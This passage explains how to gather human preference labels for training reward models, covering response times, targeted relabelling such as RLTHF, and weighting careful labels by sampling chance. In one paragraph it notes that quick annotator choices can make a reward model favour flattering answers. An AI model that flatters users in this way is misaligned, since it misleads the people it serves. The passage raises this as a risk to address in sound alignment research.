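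Response times help most when nearly everyone agrees. Without them, it would take thousands of labels to tell reliably whether 99% or 99.9% of people prefer A, but in the model the 99.9% group takes only about two-thirds as long to decide as the 99% group. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times significantly improved predictions on datasets of image preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses them to estimate how strong a preference is.

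Response times measure the strength of the immediate preference. If annotators quickly and confidently choose a flattering answer that they would reject the next day, adding response times will make the reward model favour flattery even more.

### Which items deserve careful labels?

A common approach is to use careful labels where quick ones are probably wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had a language model label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. They ranked the pairs by how far the reward model scored the response labelled as better above the other one. Where it scored that response much lower, they reversed the label automatically, and people labelled the doubtful pairs ranked next to those. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as full human annotation, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

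How much of the budget to spend on human checking depends on how often the model is wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the model's error rate first, then paying people to check that share of the items plus a margin, because the model will miss some of its own mistakes. Checking an extra 10% nearly closed the gap with fully correct labels on four of six datasets.

Another approach is to relabel the uncertain items. Sheng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which items to relabel when 60% of labels were correct. Relabeling items in turn gave an average accuracy of 73.7%, choosing items with uncertain labels gave 76.4%, choosing items the classifier was unsure about gave 78.8%, and combining the last two methods gave 79.5%. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend choosing varied pairs with moderate differences in reward.

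A modest change on reflection also matters most in close calls. If support for A falls from 90% to 80%, A is still well ahead, but a fall from 55% to 45% reverses the reward gap, and training then favours B.

But these methods can miss the labels that most need reflection. Xu and colleagues measured success by agreement with ordinary human labels, so their method finds cases where the AI departs from people's usual judgments, not cases where people would change their judgments after reflection. If 90% of annotators liked an answer at first sight but only 40% liked it a week later, the first labels would show little disagreement, and the language model and reward model would show little uncertainty.

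The company therefore needs to give every item some chance of a careful label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues calculated the best chances for estimating an average. Each item's chance, capped at 100%, should be proportional to the square root of the quick label's expected squared error. For yes-or-no labels, that squared error is the switch rate. If 36% of people switch on one kind of request and 4% on another, the first should get three times as many careful labels per item, even though its switch rate is nine times as high.

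To keep the estimate unbiased, the company divides each observed change by the item's chance of getting a careful label. If it sends 20% of close calls and 2% of apparently settled items for careful labelling, a change on a close call counts five times and one on a settled item counts fifty times. A few changes on apparently settled items can therefore strongly affect the estimate, so the lower chance shouldn't be too close to zero.

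In a test on chatbot comparisons, this approach reached a given precision for about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive rater. But both raters were language models, and the researchers could use earlier comparisons to estimate where the cheap one would fail. On datasets where errors were hard to predict, choosing items this way was little better than choosing them at random.

A company that starts collecting reflective labels has no such history, so it should collect its first careful labels on a random sample of each kind of request. If 38 people each give both a quick and a careful judgment, and 15% of them switch, the margin of error on the net shift is about 11 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a 15-point shift on advice about workplace conflicts, but not a 5-point one.
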